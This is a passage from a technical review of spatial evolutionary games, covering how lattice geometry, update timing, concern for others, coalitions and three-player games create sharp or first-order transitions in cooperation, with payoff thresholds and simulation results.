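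A four-site calculation reproduces the onset of the imbalance but puts it at r = 0.0223, about three times too high, and puts the extinction of cooperators at 0.0893, more than twice too high. It also explains little about which absorbing state a finite population reaches. To explain this, Hauert and Szabó consider what happens once one group has become uniform. Defectors in the other group then earn 4r more than cooperators, whichever strategy the first group has adopted. At such small r this hardly affects who copies whom, so the second group drifts almost at random, and each strategy's chance of taking over is close to its current share. Because the shares are unequal by then, the second group usually ends up with the opposite strategy to the first. Universal defection is less common, and universal cooperation is the rarest result. In the usual outcome, each player's four partners all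 use the opposite strategy, and the average payoff is exactly half that of full cooperation.

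## Simulations in which players always copy the best neighbour

When players always copy their best-paid neighbour, cooperation can survive at much higher temptations T than it does with noisy imitation, where it survives on the square lattice only slightly above T = 1. The share of cooperators also changes in steps rather than smoothly as T varies.

In the model that Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced in 1992, each player on a square lattice plays with the eight players around her, with S = 0 and T above 1. All players revise their strategies at once and without noise, so only the starting arrangement can be random. The original model also adds 1 to each cooperator's payoff for a game against herself. Many later studies leave this out, which lowers the thresholds.

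### Why the share of cooperators changes in steps

Each player has eight neighbours and does not play against herself, so a cooperator earns a whole number from 0 to 8, and a defector earns T times such a number. Players respond only to which payoff is larger, so raising T has no effect until one of a defector's possible payoffs overtakes one of a cooperator's. Between 1 and 2, this happens at ten values of T: 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, also lists 9/5, but a cooperator can earn 9 only if she plays against herself.

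Two lattices with the same starting arrangement evolve identically at T = 1.61 and T = 1.66. At values of T where some payoffs tie, the outcome can differ from the outcomes just above and just below. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) found this at T = 1.4, where the share of cooperators differed from the shares at 1.3999 and 1.4001.

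*Spatial social dilemmas* gives the general formula for four neighbours. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours ties with a defector who has m of them when

$$T=\frac{n+(4-n)S}{m}.$$

A defector with four cooperating neighbours always earns the most if T is above 1, so only m = 1, 2 and 3 matter. With n from 0 to 4, this gives 15 lines, which divide the T–S plane into regions. All games within a region have the same outcome. The share of cooperators jumps across most of the lines, sometimes in an unexpected direction. At T = 1.4, for example, raising S from 0.5 to 0.65 lets a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earn more than a defector with two (2.95 against 2.8), but the share of cooperators falls sharply and recovers only at a still higher S.

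### Blocks that grow, stand still or vanish

Most of the steps have little effect on the share of cooperators. To find the ones that matter, take a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors, with eight neighbours each and S = 0. The payoffs are:

```
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
2T    3    5    3   2T
3T    5    8    5   3T      the inner 3 × 3 players cooperate
2T    3    5    3   2T
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
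```

A defector facing the middle of a side earns 3T, the most that any defector earns here. She also touches the cooperator in the middle of that side, who earns 5. If T is below 5/3, 3T is less than 5, so she and the defectors on either side of her copy that cooperator and the block grows. A defector at one of the outer corners touches only one cooperator, who earns 3, and two defectors who earn 2T. She copies the cooperator only if T is below 3/2, so between 3/2 and 5/3 the block grows along its sides but not at its corners.

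When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block no longer grows, but it doesn't shrink either, because every member is or touches the central cooperator, whose payoff of 8 is higher than 3T. Above 8/3, the block disappears in two steps.

Nowak also considers a single defector among cooperators. She earns 8T, more than anyone near her, so all eight neighbours copy her. Each defector at a corner of the resulting 3 × 3 block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, while cooperators a little further away earn 8. The block can therefore expand only if T is above 8/5.

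| Temptation T | One defector among cooperators | 3 × 3 cooperators among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | Becomes a block of 9, shrinks back to 1, and repeats | Grows in all directions |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | Becomes 9, then a cross of 5, then 1, and repeats | Grows in all directions |
| 7/5 to 3/2 | Becomes a fixed block of 9 | Grows in all directions |
| 3/2 to 8/5 | Becomes a fixed block of 9 | Grows along its sides |
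| 8/5 to 5/3 | Keeps spreading | Grows along its sides |
| 5/3 to 8/3 | Keeps spreading | Stays as it is |
| Above 8/3 | Keeps spreading | Vanishes |

Both strategies can expand when the temptation payoff is between 8/5 and 5/3. Defectors advance at corners and cooperators along straight borders, so clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up. Nowak found that in a large enough lattice about 30 per cent of players cooperate at any time, almost regardless of the starting arrangement. A lattice that starts with one defector develops a growing, carpet-like pattern with the same share of cooperators. Cooperators dominate below 8/5, although lines of defectors can survive between their territories, and defectors dominate above 5/3. In both ranges the final share of cooperators depends strongly on how the population started.

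If players also play against themselves, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster earns 6 and one surrounded by cooperators earns 9. Both strategies then expand when the temptation payoff is between 9/5 and 2, the range in which the original model showed its liveliest patterns.

### The collapse at T = 5/3

*Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) measured the whole curve for players who do not play against themselves. The simulations ran 1,000 times for 100 steps at each temptation value, on a lattice of 100 × 100 players, half of them cooperators at the start. A program sorted the surviving clusters of cooperators by shape.

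| Temptation T | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.883 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 |
| 1.65 and 1.66 | 0.209 |
| 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 | 0.00022 |
| 1.80 to 1.95 | 0.00005 |

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse "kinetic rather than critical". On this account, rectangles of cooperators can still grow, but the smaller, more irregular clusters that help cooperation spread at lower temptations stop expanding, so too few seeds remain. Above a temptation of 5/3, the only clusters that survive are complete rectangles of at least 3 × 3 players.

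The share of cooperators in the table collapses twice, for different reasons. The first drop, from 0.883 to 0.209, occurs across 1.60. Payoffs tie at exactly this value, 8/5, so the share of 0.430 there is a special case rather than part of a gradual decline. Rectangles of cooperators can grow on both sides of 8/5, but defectors begin to win at corners above it, so the kinetic account is reasonable for this drop. At 5/3, cooperators on a straight side stop beating the defectors opposite them, so the second drop, from 0.209 to 0.00022, does come from a loss of growth.

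Under this rule, a player copies the highest-earning neighbour however small the difference in earnings. A straight border advances one row per step at both T = 1.61 and T = 1.66, and the identical results for T = 1.65 and T = 1.66 confirm that the size of the difference has no effect. Segovia-Martin also treats 5 − 3T as the speed at which a block grows and argues that growth slows as T approaches 5/3, which these results contradict.

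The size of the lattice affects the mean share of cooperators, 0.209, more than the 100-step limit does. The share varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.140. Both values would result if 69 per cent of the runs had settled at a share of 0.303, which is very close to Nowak's 30 per cent, and the rest had lost all their cooperators. The number of clusters, which averaged 64.6 with a standard deviation of 43.3, implies the same split. This split is inferred from averages, and the individual runs could confirm or refute it.

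If 31 per cent of lattices of this size end up without a seed, the average lattice has about 1.2 seeds. A lattice twice as wide would have nearly five and would lose all of them in about 1 run in 100. A 400 × 400 lattice would practically never lose all its seeds, so the average between 8/5 and 5/3 should rise from 21 to about 30 per cent. Longer runs would add little, since seeds at this density only have to spread over about fifty sites before they meet.

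Above 5/3, neither a longer run nor a larger lattice would change the average much. The surviving blocks of cooperators are frozen, and Segovia-Martin counted an average of 0.226 per lattice. A lattice of 1,000 × 1,000 players should therefore contain about 23 blocks, which is still roughly 2 cooperators in 10,000 players. Defection fills nearly all of a large lattice, and fills it completely only if the starting arrangement contains no suitable block.

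Such blocks are rare because they have to survive the first few steps of a random start. A stray cooperator beside a block adds T to the payoff of each defector she touches, and one of these defectors may then have a higher payoff than the block's members before the block is complete.

Segovia-Martin repeated the runs on a random network in which everyone again had eight partners. The share of cooperators fell at much lower values of T, from 0.917 at T = 1.10 to 0.635 at 1.15 and 0.190 at 1.45, and was about 0.003 from 1.55 on. Such a network has very few triangles, so cooperators cannot form blocks. The most common surviving groups were stars, each made up of one cooperator and her eight cooperating partners. The central player earns 8, and her partners keep copying her however many defectors surround them. The high plateau of cooperation up to T = 8/5 therefore requires the geometry of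 the lattice as well as the copying rule.

### One clock for everybody

In Nowak and May's model, all players update their strategies at the same time, which people in real societies do not do. Huberman and Glance (1993) warned in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that a digital simulation can behave differently from the system it is meant to represent. When they let players update one at a time, cooperation disappeared in a game where it had persisted under simultaneous updating.

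The payoffs along a straight border show how this can happen. Take T = 1.83, with each player also playing against herself, and suppose that a single defector has just switched:

```
D  D  D  D  D  D
D  D  z  x  D  D      x has just become a cooperator, z defects
C  C  C  C  C  C
C  C  C  C  C  C
```

Player x earns 4, from three cooperating neighbours and herself. Player z, a defector, now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4T = 7.32, while the cooperators below x earn 7. When x next revises, the best-paid player she can see is therefore a defector, and she switches back to defection. If the whole row had switched together, no cooperator would have been exposed in this way, and the next row would have switched one step later.

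A defector who advances ahead of the others earns more, while a cooperator who does so earns less. At T = 1.83, a defector at the corner of a block earns 5T = 9.15, more than the 9 that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns. If the cooperator diagonally opposite copies this defector, the new defector has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 12.81. Updating all players at the same time protects cooperators because whole rows advance together.

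Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009), they showed that cooperation survives for part of the range of the temptation T when players update one at a time. Simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating give similar results for some values of T but different results between 1.8 and 2. Nowak and his colleagues also defended simultaneous updating for biological cases in which a season of interaction comes before a season of reproduction.

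Roca and colleagues later compared the two kinds of timing across the T–S plane. The results were nearly identical when players copied a better-paid neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Timing mattered mainly when players always copied the best neighbour, and mostly in snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. They place Huberman and Glance's game in this region, but their own simulations leave out each player's game against itself. Without that game, cooperation at S = 0 has already collapsed at these values of T when all players update at once. Their survey is therefore better evidence of how widespread the effect is than of what happens in Huberman and Glance's game.

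When players always copy their best neighbour, cooperation doesn't generally require all players to update at the same time, but it does in the parameter range where the original model's patterns change most.

### Between one clock and none

Saif and Gade looked for the point at which the timing of revisions begins to matter. They kept the original payoffs, including each player's game against itself, fixed T at 1.83, and let each player revise its strategy with probability p in every step. All players revise together at p = 1, and effectively one at a time when p is very small.

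With p a little below 1, most of a row switches together, but a few players miss the step. A defector left behind has three cooperators below her and one on each side. She earns 9.15, again more than any cooperator can, so neighbours who revise in the next step copy her. This happens more often when more players miss a step.

Starting with 70 per cent cooperators, Saif and Gade found three kinds of behaviour:

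- At low p, the population quickly reached all-defect.
- In a narrow range of higher p, a mixture of both strategies lasted a long time and then collapsed. Its average lifetime grew exponentially towards the upper end of this range.
- Above that range, the mixture persisted for as long as the simulations ran.

On a 60 × 60 lattice the mixture still collapsed at p = 0.8925 but survived at p = 0.905. Saif and Gade extrapolated to an infinite lattice and put the threshold at 0.8678. The share of cooperators jumped there, so they concluded that the transition into all-defect is first-order. Transitions into an absorbing state are usually continuous, as is the loss of cooperation among the noisy imitators of the previous section.

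### How to tell a first-order transition from other jumps

A sudden drop in cooperation is, by itself, weak evidence of a first-order transition. Roca and colleagues note in their review that cooperators disappear discontinuously under deterministic rules such as this one. But the step at T = 5/3 occurs because the defector facing a block copies it on one side of that value and not on the other. Every temptation between 8/5 and 5/3 produces the same history. In a first-order transition, the players' behaviour changes gradually, as it does with p, but the population's response jumps. Saif and Gade looked for four signs of such a transition.

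The mixture lasts longer as p approaches the threshold from below, as a metastable phase would. But any small population near the end of a coexistence phase may also last a while and then die out by chance, so a long lifetime doesn't show that the mixture is metastable.

**Two groups of outcomes.** At a first-order transition, a finite lattice is sometimes in one phase and sometimes in the other, and rarely in between. The Binder cumulant detects this from the share of cooperators ρ,

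$$U=1-\frac{\langle\rho^4\rangle}{3\langle\rho^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages over many measurements. If ρ is always the same, U is 2/3. If ρ takes one fixed value half the time and is zero the other half, U is 1/3, and it falls further as the zeros become more common. Once everything is in the all-defect state the formula breaks down, because it divides zero by zero. Saif and Gade therefore added 0.001 to every share, which returns U to 2/3 there. They found a clear minimum between the two ends.

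A minimum in U is weaker evidence of a first-order transition in populations that can die out than it is in magnets. A small lattice near a continuous transition also produces some runs with cooperators and some without, which lowers U in the same way. The runs between 8/5 and 5/3 in Segovia-Martin's study appear to be such a mixture, although nothing in that range resembles a first-order transition.

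On a finite lattice, the apparent threshold differs from the true one by an amount that depends on the lattice's width, L. At a first-order transition, this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/L², so doubling the width cuts it to a quarter. For the directed percolation transitions of the noisy imitators, it shrinks roughly as L^−1.36, so doubling the width leaves about 39 per cent. Saif and Gade's thresholds lay on a straight line when plotted against 1/L². Of the four tests, measuring how the threshold shifts with lattice size best separates the two possibilities, provided the lattices cover a wide enough range of sizes.

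Players who only copy their neighbours cannot bring cooperation back once everyone defects. To look for a hysteresis loop, Saif and Gade therefore kept at least 5 players in 10,000 cooperating on a 200 × 200 lattice while they lowered and raised p in steps of 0.005. Keeping so few cooperators would remove a continuous transition but not a first-order one. They found a loop, which narrowed when they waited longer at each value of p. A metastable phase would produce such a loop, but so would a continuous transition if the population settled too slowly to keep up with the changes in p. To exclude slow settling as the cause, the loop would have to persist with much longer waits.

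Together with the jump, all four signs suggest that the transition is most likely first-order. The evidence is weaker because the lattices were small. The runs that show the jump and the hysteresis used 100 × 100 and 200 × 200 players, whereas studies of noisy imitation have used up to several thousand on a side. Saif and Gade also varied the timing at only one temptation, so their result describes a border on a map of T and p but doesn't show that defection takes over through a first-order transition as T rises.

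### Other rules on the same map

Most of these results concern the line S = 0. Roca and colleagues simulated 1,681 games across the T–S plane, with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, both in steps of 0.05. For each game, they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 steps with 10,000 players. They compared several update rules on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours. They also simulated random networks with the same number of partners, to separate the effect of the lattice from the effect of having few partners.

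The runs had to be longer than those in an earlier survey by Christoph Hauert, which stopped after 48 steps on a 51 × 51 lattice. Roca and colleagues found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle under the rules that involve chance, especially in stag hunts near the border between full cooperation and full defection, where clusters grow slowly. Populations settle much faster when players copy the best neighbour.

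The border for these imitators follows from two players facing each other across a straight line. With eight neighbours, the cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones and earns 5 + 3S. The defector earns 3T. They tie at

$$T-S=\frac53 .$$

On a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the cooperator earns 4 + 2S and the defector 2T, so the border, where these payoffs are equal, is T − S = 2. The line T − S = 5/3 crosses the prisoner's dilemma region from S = −2/3 at T = 1 to T = 5/3 at S = 0, whereas the myopic players' border, T − S = 1, only touches the region at a corner. The triangle on the cooperative side of the 5/3 line covers 22 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma games on the map. Nearly all the stag hunts are also on that side.

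A block of 2 × 3 cooperators is enough to start this expansion, because the two players in the middle of its long sides earn 5 when S = 0. Roca and colleagues found the border in the same place whether a third, a half or two thirds of the players cooperated at the start. Under proportional imitation, the border in the stag hunt depended on the starting share of cooperators.

In the prisoner's dilemma, lattices helped cooperation considerably when players copied their best neighbour, but hardly at all under the other rules. Even with the best-neighbour rule, a lattice with four neighbours per player helped little more than a random network. In the stag hunt, lattices helped cooperation under the other rules too, particularly lattices with triangles, where a new cooperator is likely to share other cooperating neighbours with the player she copied.

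The comparison also resolved a contradiction about the snowdrift game. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli, who had players copy their best neighbour, reported in 1996 that a lattice promotes cooperation in this game. Hauert and Doebeli, who used proportional imitation, reported in 2004 that a lattice often inhibits it. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule on both sides of S = 0, the effect of the lattice changed smoothly between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

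### Where the pattern never settles

In the window between 8/5 and 5/3, the share of cooperators is nearly constant while the pattern keeps changing. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, mapped where in the T–S plane such chaos occurs. The players in this study have four neighbours, both for playing and for copying. (Aydogmus says that Nowak and May used four neighbours for playing and eight for copying, but Nowak's own account has eight for both.)

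The method starts with two copies of a lattice that differ in a few players' strategies. One number gives how many players differ after a single step for each player who differed at first. If it is above 1, small differences grow. Another number gives the share of players who still differ in the long run. Aydogmus measured both on 50 × 50 lattices that started with 20, 50 or 80 per cent cooperators, and obtained four kinds of behaviour:

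| | Differences vanish in the long run | Differences persist |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences shrink at first | Order | Subcritical chaos |
| Small differences grow at first | Transient chaos | Sustained chaos |

The region of transient chaos is large. In the harmony game, for example, a population that starts with 20 per cent cooperators amplifies small differences for a while, but then everyone cooperates and the differences vanish. Persistent differences occupy a smaller region, and three payoff ties mark its borders whatever the starting share:

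| Cooperating neighbours of the cooperator | Cooperating neighbours of the defector | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | T = 4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | S = 2T − 3 |
| 1 | 1 | S = (T − 1)/3 |

All three lines are among the 15 in *Spatial social dilemmas*. The first matters because, once T exceeds 4/3, a defector inside a cluster of cooperators earns more than even a cooperator surrounded entirely by other cooperators. Below the second line, the borders between the strategies settle into stable stripes. When T is above 1.6, the third line becomes the lower limit, and a pair of cooperators can no longer survive below it.

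Most of this region lies in the snowdrift game. The part in the prisoner's dilemma is a triangle that runs from T = 4/3 to 3/2 at S = 0 and narrows to a point at T = 4/3, S = −1/3. It covers less than 3 per cent of the dilemma games on Roca and colleagues' map. Nowak had found ever-changing patterns with four neighbours over the same range of T at S = 0.

In the region of subcritical chaos, a change to one player's strategy usually dies out, but a large enough disturbance keeps the whole lattice changing. Aydogmus checked that the changes persisted on lattices of up to 200 × 200 players and in runs of 100,000 steps. Whether the population freezes therefore depends on the size of the disturbance as well as on the payoffs.

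## Models with a jump inside the prisoner's dilemma

When selfish players use the myopic update, the first-order line S = T − 1 stops at the corner where the prisoner's dilemma begins. If they instead copy neighbours with errors on the square lattice, the fraction of cooperators in the dilemma falls continuously to zero. Theorists have tried changing the players' motives and letting them decide together, interact in groups of three, move around or accumulate wealth. Most of these changes produce a sharp boundary inside the dilemma, but only some of the boundaries separate two phases that can each persist on the other's side.

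### Players who care about their neighbours

Szabó and Szolnoki had every myopic player put the same weight Q on her co-player's payoff and 1 − Q on her own. At Q = 0 she is selfish. At Q = 1/2, which they call fraternal, she values both payoffs equally, and at Q = 1 she values only her co-player's.

If both players cooperate, each gets 1, so the weighted average is also 1. If both defect, it is 0. Only the mixed outcomes change:

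$$T' = (1-Q)T+QS,\qquad S'=(1-Q)S+QT .$$

Players with concern Q therefore behave exactly like selfish players in the game with payoffs T′ and S′, and the low-noise diagram for selfish players carries over. Its three borders were T = 1 between all-cooperate and the chessboard, S = 0 between all-defect and the chessboard, and S = T − 1 between all-cooperate and all-defect. The last one becomes S′ = T′ − 1. Since T′ − S′ = (1 − 2Q)(T − S), it is the line

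$$S = T-\frac{1}{1-2Q}.$$

All three borders meet where T′ = 1 and S′ = 0. Solving these two equations for the original payoffs gives

$$T=\frac{1-Q}{1-2Q},\qquad S=-\frac{Q}{1-2Q}.$$

For any Q between 0 and 1/2, this point lies inside the prisoner's dilemma region, and the first-order line passes through that region to the point.

| Q | First-order line | Enters the dilemma at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
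| 0 | S = T − 1 | only touches the corner | T = 1, S = 0 |
| 1/5 | S = T − 5/3 | T = 1, S = −2/3 | T = 4/3, S = −1/3 |
| 1/4 | S = T − 2 | T = 1, S = −1 | T = 3/2, S = −1/2 |
| 1/3 | S = T − 3 | T = 1, S = −2 | T = 2, S = −1 |

For Q = 1/3, the game halfway along its stretch of the line has T = 1.5 and S = −1.5. A lone defector among cooperators earns 6 instead of 4, but each of her four neighbours loses 2.5. With a weight of 2/3 on her own payoff and 1/3 on her neighbours' payoffs, she values this outcome at 2, compared with 4 if she cooperates. A lone cooperator among defectors loses 6 and gives her neighbours 6 in total, which she values at −2, compared with 0 if she defects. So neither phase breaks down when one player switches. The players' material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but their weighted payoffs form a stag hunt with T′ = 0.5 and S′ = −0.5.

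That is the stag hunt for which Onsager's solution gave the size of the jump, so the jump here is just as large at the same noise level. It takes less noise to remove the jump nearer the end of the line. At K = 0.25, the jump persists up to about T = 1.78 and S = −1.22.

Here all players cooperate beyond the transition, apart from rare errors. The evidence that the transition is first-order is as good as it is for selfish players, because the two models are mathematically the same. Szabó and Szolnoki also simulated Q = 1/3 at K = 0.25 and found the same three phases and the same kinds of transition as at Q = 0, but with a smaller all-defect region.

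### What concern for others does to a given game

Suppose the payoffs stay fixed while Q, the concern for others, rises from zero. Adding the formulas for T′ and S′ gives T′ + S′ = T + S, so this sum doesn't depend on Q. In magnetic terms, Q changes the field but not the coupling. The sum therefore determines how cooperation emerges as Q increases.

If T + S is below 1, the population jumps from all-defect to all-cooperate at

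$$Q^*=\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{T-S}\right).$$

If T + S is above 1, the population passes through the chessboard at low noise, and both transitions are continuous. In the standard dilemma with T = 2 and S = −0.5, everyone defects when Q is below 0.2, the chessboard forms between 0.2 and 0.4, and everyone cooperates above 0.4. Players average less in the chessboard than under full cooperation, 3 compared with 4.

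The donation game lies on the border between these cases, where T + S = 1. Each player still ignores what her neighbours do, so her chance of cooperating rises smoothly with Q and passes one half at Q = c/(b + c), for cost c and benefit b. This is equivalent to bQ/(1 − Q) = c, which is Hamilton's rule for helping relatives with Q/(1 − Q) in place of relatedness. Szabó and Szolnoki trace the idea of weighting payoffs in this way to work on animal relatives by Alan Grafen and John Maynard Smith.

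At Q = 1/2 the first-order line has moved to infinity. T′ and S′ both equal (T + S)/2, and the potential of a link is half the total payoff of the two players: 1 for two cooperators, (T + S)/2 for a mixed pair and 0 for two defectors. Two cooperators always have a higher potential than two defectors, so all-defect never maximises the potential, whatever T and S are. Players who maximise the potential also maximise the population's total income. They all cooperate if T + S is below 2 and form a chessboard if it is above 2.

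An all-defect region appears again when Q exceeds 1/2, but it lies where S is larger than T, so it never includes the prisoner's dilemma. At Q = 1 each player cares only about the other's payoff, which has the effect of exchanging T and S. For example, T = −0.5 and S = 1.5 define a harmony game, in which a selfish player always does better by cooperating. A player who cares only about her partner defects instead, because this gives a cooperating partner 1.5 rather than 1 and a defecting partner 0 rather than −0.5. Everyone therefore defects and earns nothing. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the "lovers' dilemma" and compare it to O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, in which a husband pawns his watch to buy combs for his wife's hair while she sells her hair to buy him a watch fob.

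### Egoists and fraternal players together

A model in which every player has the same Q cannot show whether concern for others could survive among egoists. Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), in *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, let players choose their attitude as well as their strategy. Each player is either an egoist (Q = 0) or fraternal (Q = 1/2), and either cooperates or defects. When a player revises, she considers one of the four combinations of attitude and strategy at random and adopts it with a probability that depends on the change in her utility, calculated with the new attitude's Q.

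In most of the prisoner's dilemma, egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators form a chessboard. Each egoist has four cooperating neighbours and gets 4T by defecting, more than the 4 she would get by cooperating. Each fraternal player has four defecting neighbours and counts half of each pair's combined income, for a total of 2(T + S). She would get 0 by defecting, so she cooperates as long as T + S is positive. Below the line S = −T, all players defect, and egoists and fraternal players are mixed at random. The transition is continuous, and only half the players cooperate on the chessboard side.

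The model still has a first-order line, but only in the stag hunt. At a step in the border between the phases, a player has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. If she defects, she does best as an egoist, which gives her 2T. If she cooperates, she does best as a fraternal player, which gives her 2 + T + S. These are equal on the line S = T − 2. In simulations at K = 0.25, cooperation did drop suddenly at a value of T that rose linearly with S.

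A uniform population with Q = 1/4, the average of the two attitudes, has the same line, but there it would continue into the dilemma as far as T = 3/2. In the mixed population the line ends at T = 1 and S = −1, because beyond that point a defector who turns egoist can exploit the fraternal players around her. The mixture preserves some cooperation in games where selfish players would all defect, but it loses the jump to full cooperation inside the dilemma.

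The survival of fraternal players depends heavily on how players change attitudes. A fraternal cooperator on the chessboard earns a material payoff of 4S, which is negative, while her neighbours each earn 4T. She stays fraternal because as an egoist she would stop valuing what her exploiters gain. Natural selection on material payoffs would hardly favour her. *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) studies a public goods game on the square lattice with a different rule, under which players copy a neighbour's strategy and attitude together. An other-regarding player judges the neighbour by what others earn, and gives up her concern for others if selfishness seems to benefit those others more.

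### Decisions made in pairs

Neighbours can also take each other's interests into account by deciding together. In the pairwise collective update, which Szabó and colleagues introduced in 2010, two neighbours consider a random pair of new strategies and adopt it with a probability that depends on the change in their summed payoffs. One neighbour may lose from the change if the other gains more.

When everyone cooperates, two neighbours earn 8 together. If one of them defects, the defector earns 4T and the other earns 3 + S, so the pair gains when 4T + S exceeds 5. For S = 0 the threshold is T = 5/4. As T crosses this threshold, the population changes to a chessboard of cooperators and defectors, so the share of cooperators falls from 1 to one half and the average payoff from 4 to 2.5. The population does not fall into all-defect because a pair of defectors surrounded by defectors gains T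 + 4S if one of them cooperates, which is always positive at S = 0.

Simulations at several low noise levels confirmed the sharp change at T = 5/4, but it is a step in the limit of zero noise rather than a first-order transition. If a defector in the chessboard switches to cooperation, she and her partner gain jointly exactly when 4T + S is below 5. The chessboard therefore becomes unstable at the same point where full cooperation becomes stable, so both phases are never stable at the same T. At K = 0.25 the share of cooperators falls gradually instead of in a step, and chessboard order sets in only at T = 1.41.

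The two thresholds, 4T + S = 5 and T + 4S = 0, are exactly the borders of the chessboard phase for players with Q = 1/5. They match because a player who switches strategy changes her own income from four games and her neighbours' incomes from the same games, but the pair counts only one neighbour's income. The effects on her own income and on others' incomes are therefore weighted 4 to 1, as they are at Q = 1/5.

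The correspondence with Q = 1/5 also suggests that the first-order transition in the stag hunt continues into the dilemma along S = T − 5/3, from T = 1 to T = 4/3. On this line, exchanging the names of the two strategies leaves every acceptance probability of the pair rule unchanged, so neither phase is favoured. On the stretch inside the dilemma, both phases also resist all moves by a single pair:

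- Two cooperators who defect together go from 8 to 6T, a loss if T is below 4/3.
- Two defectors who cooperate together go from 0 to 2 + 6S, a loss if S is below −1/3.

The argument gives the location of a jump at low noise. This could be checked with a simulation that starts with half the lattice in each phase.

### A ring of temporary coalitions

The pair rule allows one partner to sacrifice herself for the other. Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026), in *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, ruled this out. Their players stand in a ring, each with two neighbours, and play the donation game. One random player revises at a time:

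1. With probability p she forms a coalition with a random neighbour. The two move to a new pair of strategies only if neither loses and at least one gains.
2. With probability 1 − p she decides alone and chooses her best response, which is always to defect.

If two neighbouring defectors both switch to cooperating, each gains b from the other and loses c for each of her two neighbours, a net change of b − 2c whatever their outside neighbours do. Pairs of defectors therefore agree to cooperate if b is larger than 2c, and pairs of cooperators agree to defect if b is smaller. A mixed pair never agrees to change, because any change would leave the defector worse off. On the usual scale, the threshold b = 2c is the point T = 2, S = −1, well inside the dilemma.

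For p between 0 and 1, everyone ends up defecting if b is at or below 2c. Above the threshold, coalitions keep creating cooperators while individual decisions keep removing them, and the population settles at a mixture. A pair approximation gives the share of cooperators as

$$x=\frac{7p+2-\sqrt{4+12p-15p^2}}{2(4p+1)} .$$

This is about 16 per cent at p = 0.1, one half at p = 0.5 and 73 per cent at p = 0.9. Simulations with b = 3c agreed with the formula to within one standard deviation at every p that Das Bairagya and colleagues tried. They also mapped the whole range of p, with b from c to 4c, on a 100 × 100 grid, running 500 rings of 100 players for 10,000 revisions at each setting.

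The population can leave the all-defect phase in two ways. If b rises past 2c while p is fixed, the share of cooperators jumps from zero to the value in the formula. If p rises from zero while b stays above 2c, the share grows continuously and is about 2p when p is small. The behavior changes again at p = 1, where nobody decides alone. The ring then freezes with no two defectors side by side if b is above 2c, and with no two cooperators side by side if b is below 2c.

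The jump at b = 2c resembles the steps in models where players always copy their best neighbour. Coalitions respond only to the sign of b − 2c, and the share of cooperators above the threshold does not depend on b. Any cooperators soon disappear just below the threshold, and any two neighbouring defectors can restart cooperation just above it, so sweeping b in both directions should show no hysteresis apart from a lag while the ring settles. If coalitions sometimes accepted small losses, the jump would probably become a steep but smooth rise.

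Das Bairagya and colleagues show that the threshold also holds beyond the ring, where the condition for two defectors with l neighbours each is b ≥ lc. On the square lattice this gives b = 4c, or T = 4/3 and S = −1/3, which is also where the first-order line for Q = 1/5 ends. Larger coalitions need a lower ratio b/c. If four defectors in a square decide together, each gains two cooperating partners, so b ≥ 2c is enough.

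The model's results depend on players keeping their agreements, because a player on the ring who promised to cooperate and then defected would save 2c and still receive b from her partner. In the model, coalition members are assumed to act as agreed at the moment of the joint move, and forming a coalition costs nothing. Das Bairagya and colleagues expect that a cost would shrink the cooperative phase and might eliminate it.

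### Games for three

A true first-order region inside the dilemma also appears when some of the games have three players. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) placed players on random hypergraphs, networks in which a link can join more than two players. A fraction δ of the games have three players, and players use noisy imitation. When a player's two opponents make the same choice, the payoffs are 1, 0, T and S, as in the two-player game. When one opponent cooperates and the other defects, a cooperator gets G and a defector gets W.

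If G > W, a player does better by cooperating when exactly one of the other two cooperates, but better by defecting when both cooperate or both defect. As in a stag hunt, the group needs two cooperators.

In a well-mixed population, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is a quadratic function of the share of cooperators. With a = 2(G − W) and B = T − S − 1, it can be positive somewhere in the dilemma only if

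$$\delta > \frac{B+\sqrt{-4S(T-1)}}{a+B}.$$

Civilini and colleagues simulated T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 with 1,000 players and an average of 20 games each. For a = 5, everyone defects when δ is below one third. Above that threshold, all-defect remains stable, but a second stable state appears in which at least half the players cooperate. At δ = 0.5, the formula gives a stable share of 79 per cent, which a population reaches only if at least 21 per cent cooperate at the start. The simulations matched the predicted shares and critical mass.

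Crossing the threshold makes partial cooperation possible but not certain, and the outcome depends on the starting state, as expected near a first-order transition. Villegas and Meloni confirmed the critical mass in simulations of up to 50,000 players. The chance of reaching the cooperative state rose from 0 to 1 over a range of starting shares, and the width of that range shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the population size.

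They also obtained the same jump without any three-player games. In their alternative model, encounters between two players leave short-lived memories that later make other players more or less likely to cooperate. With suitable rates, they reproduced the stable shares and critical masses of the group game. A sudden rise in cooperation with a critical mass therefore does not prove that people interact in groups.

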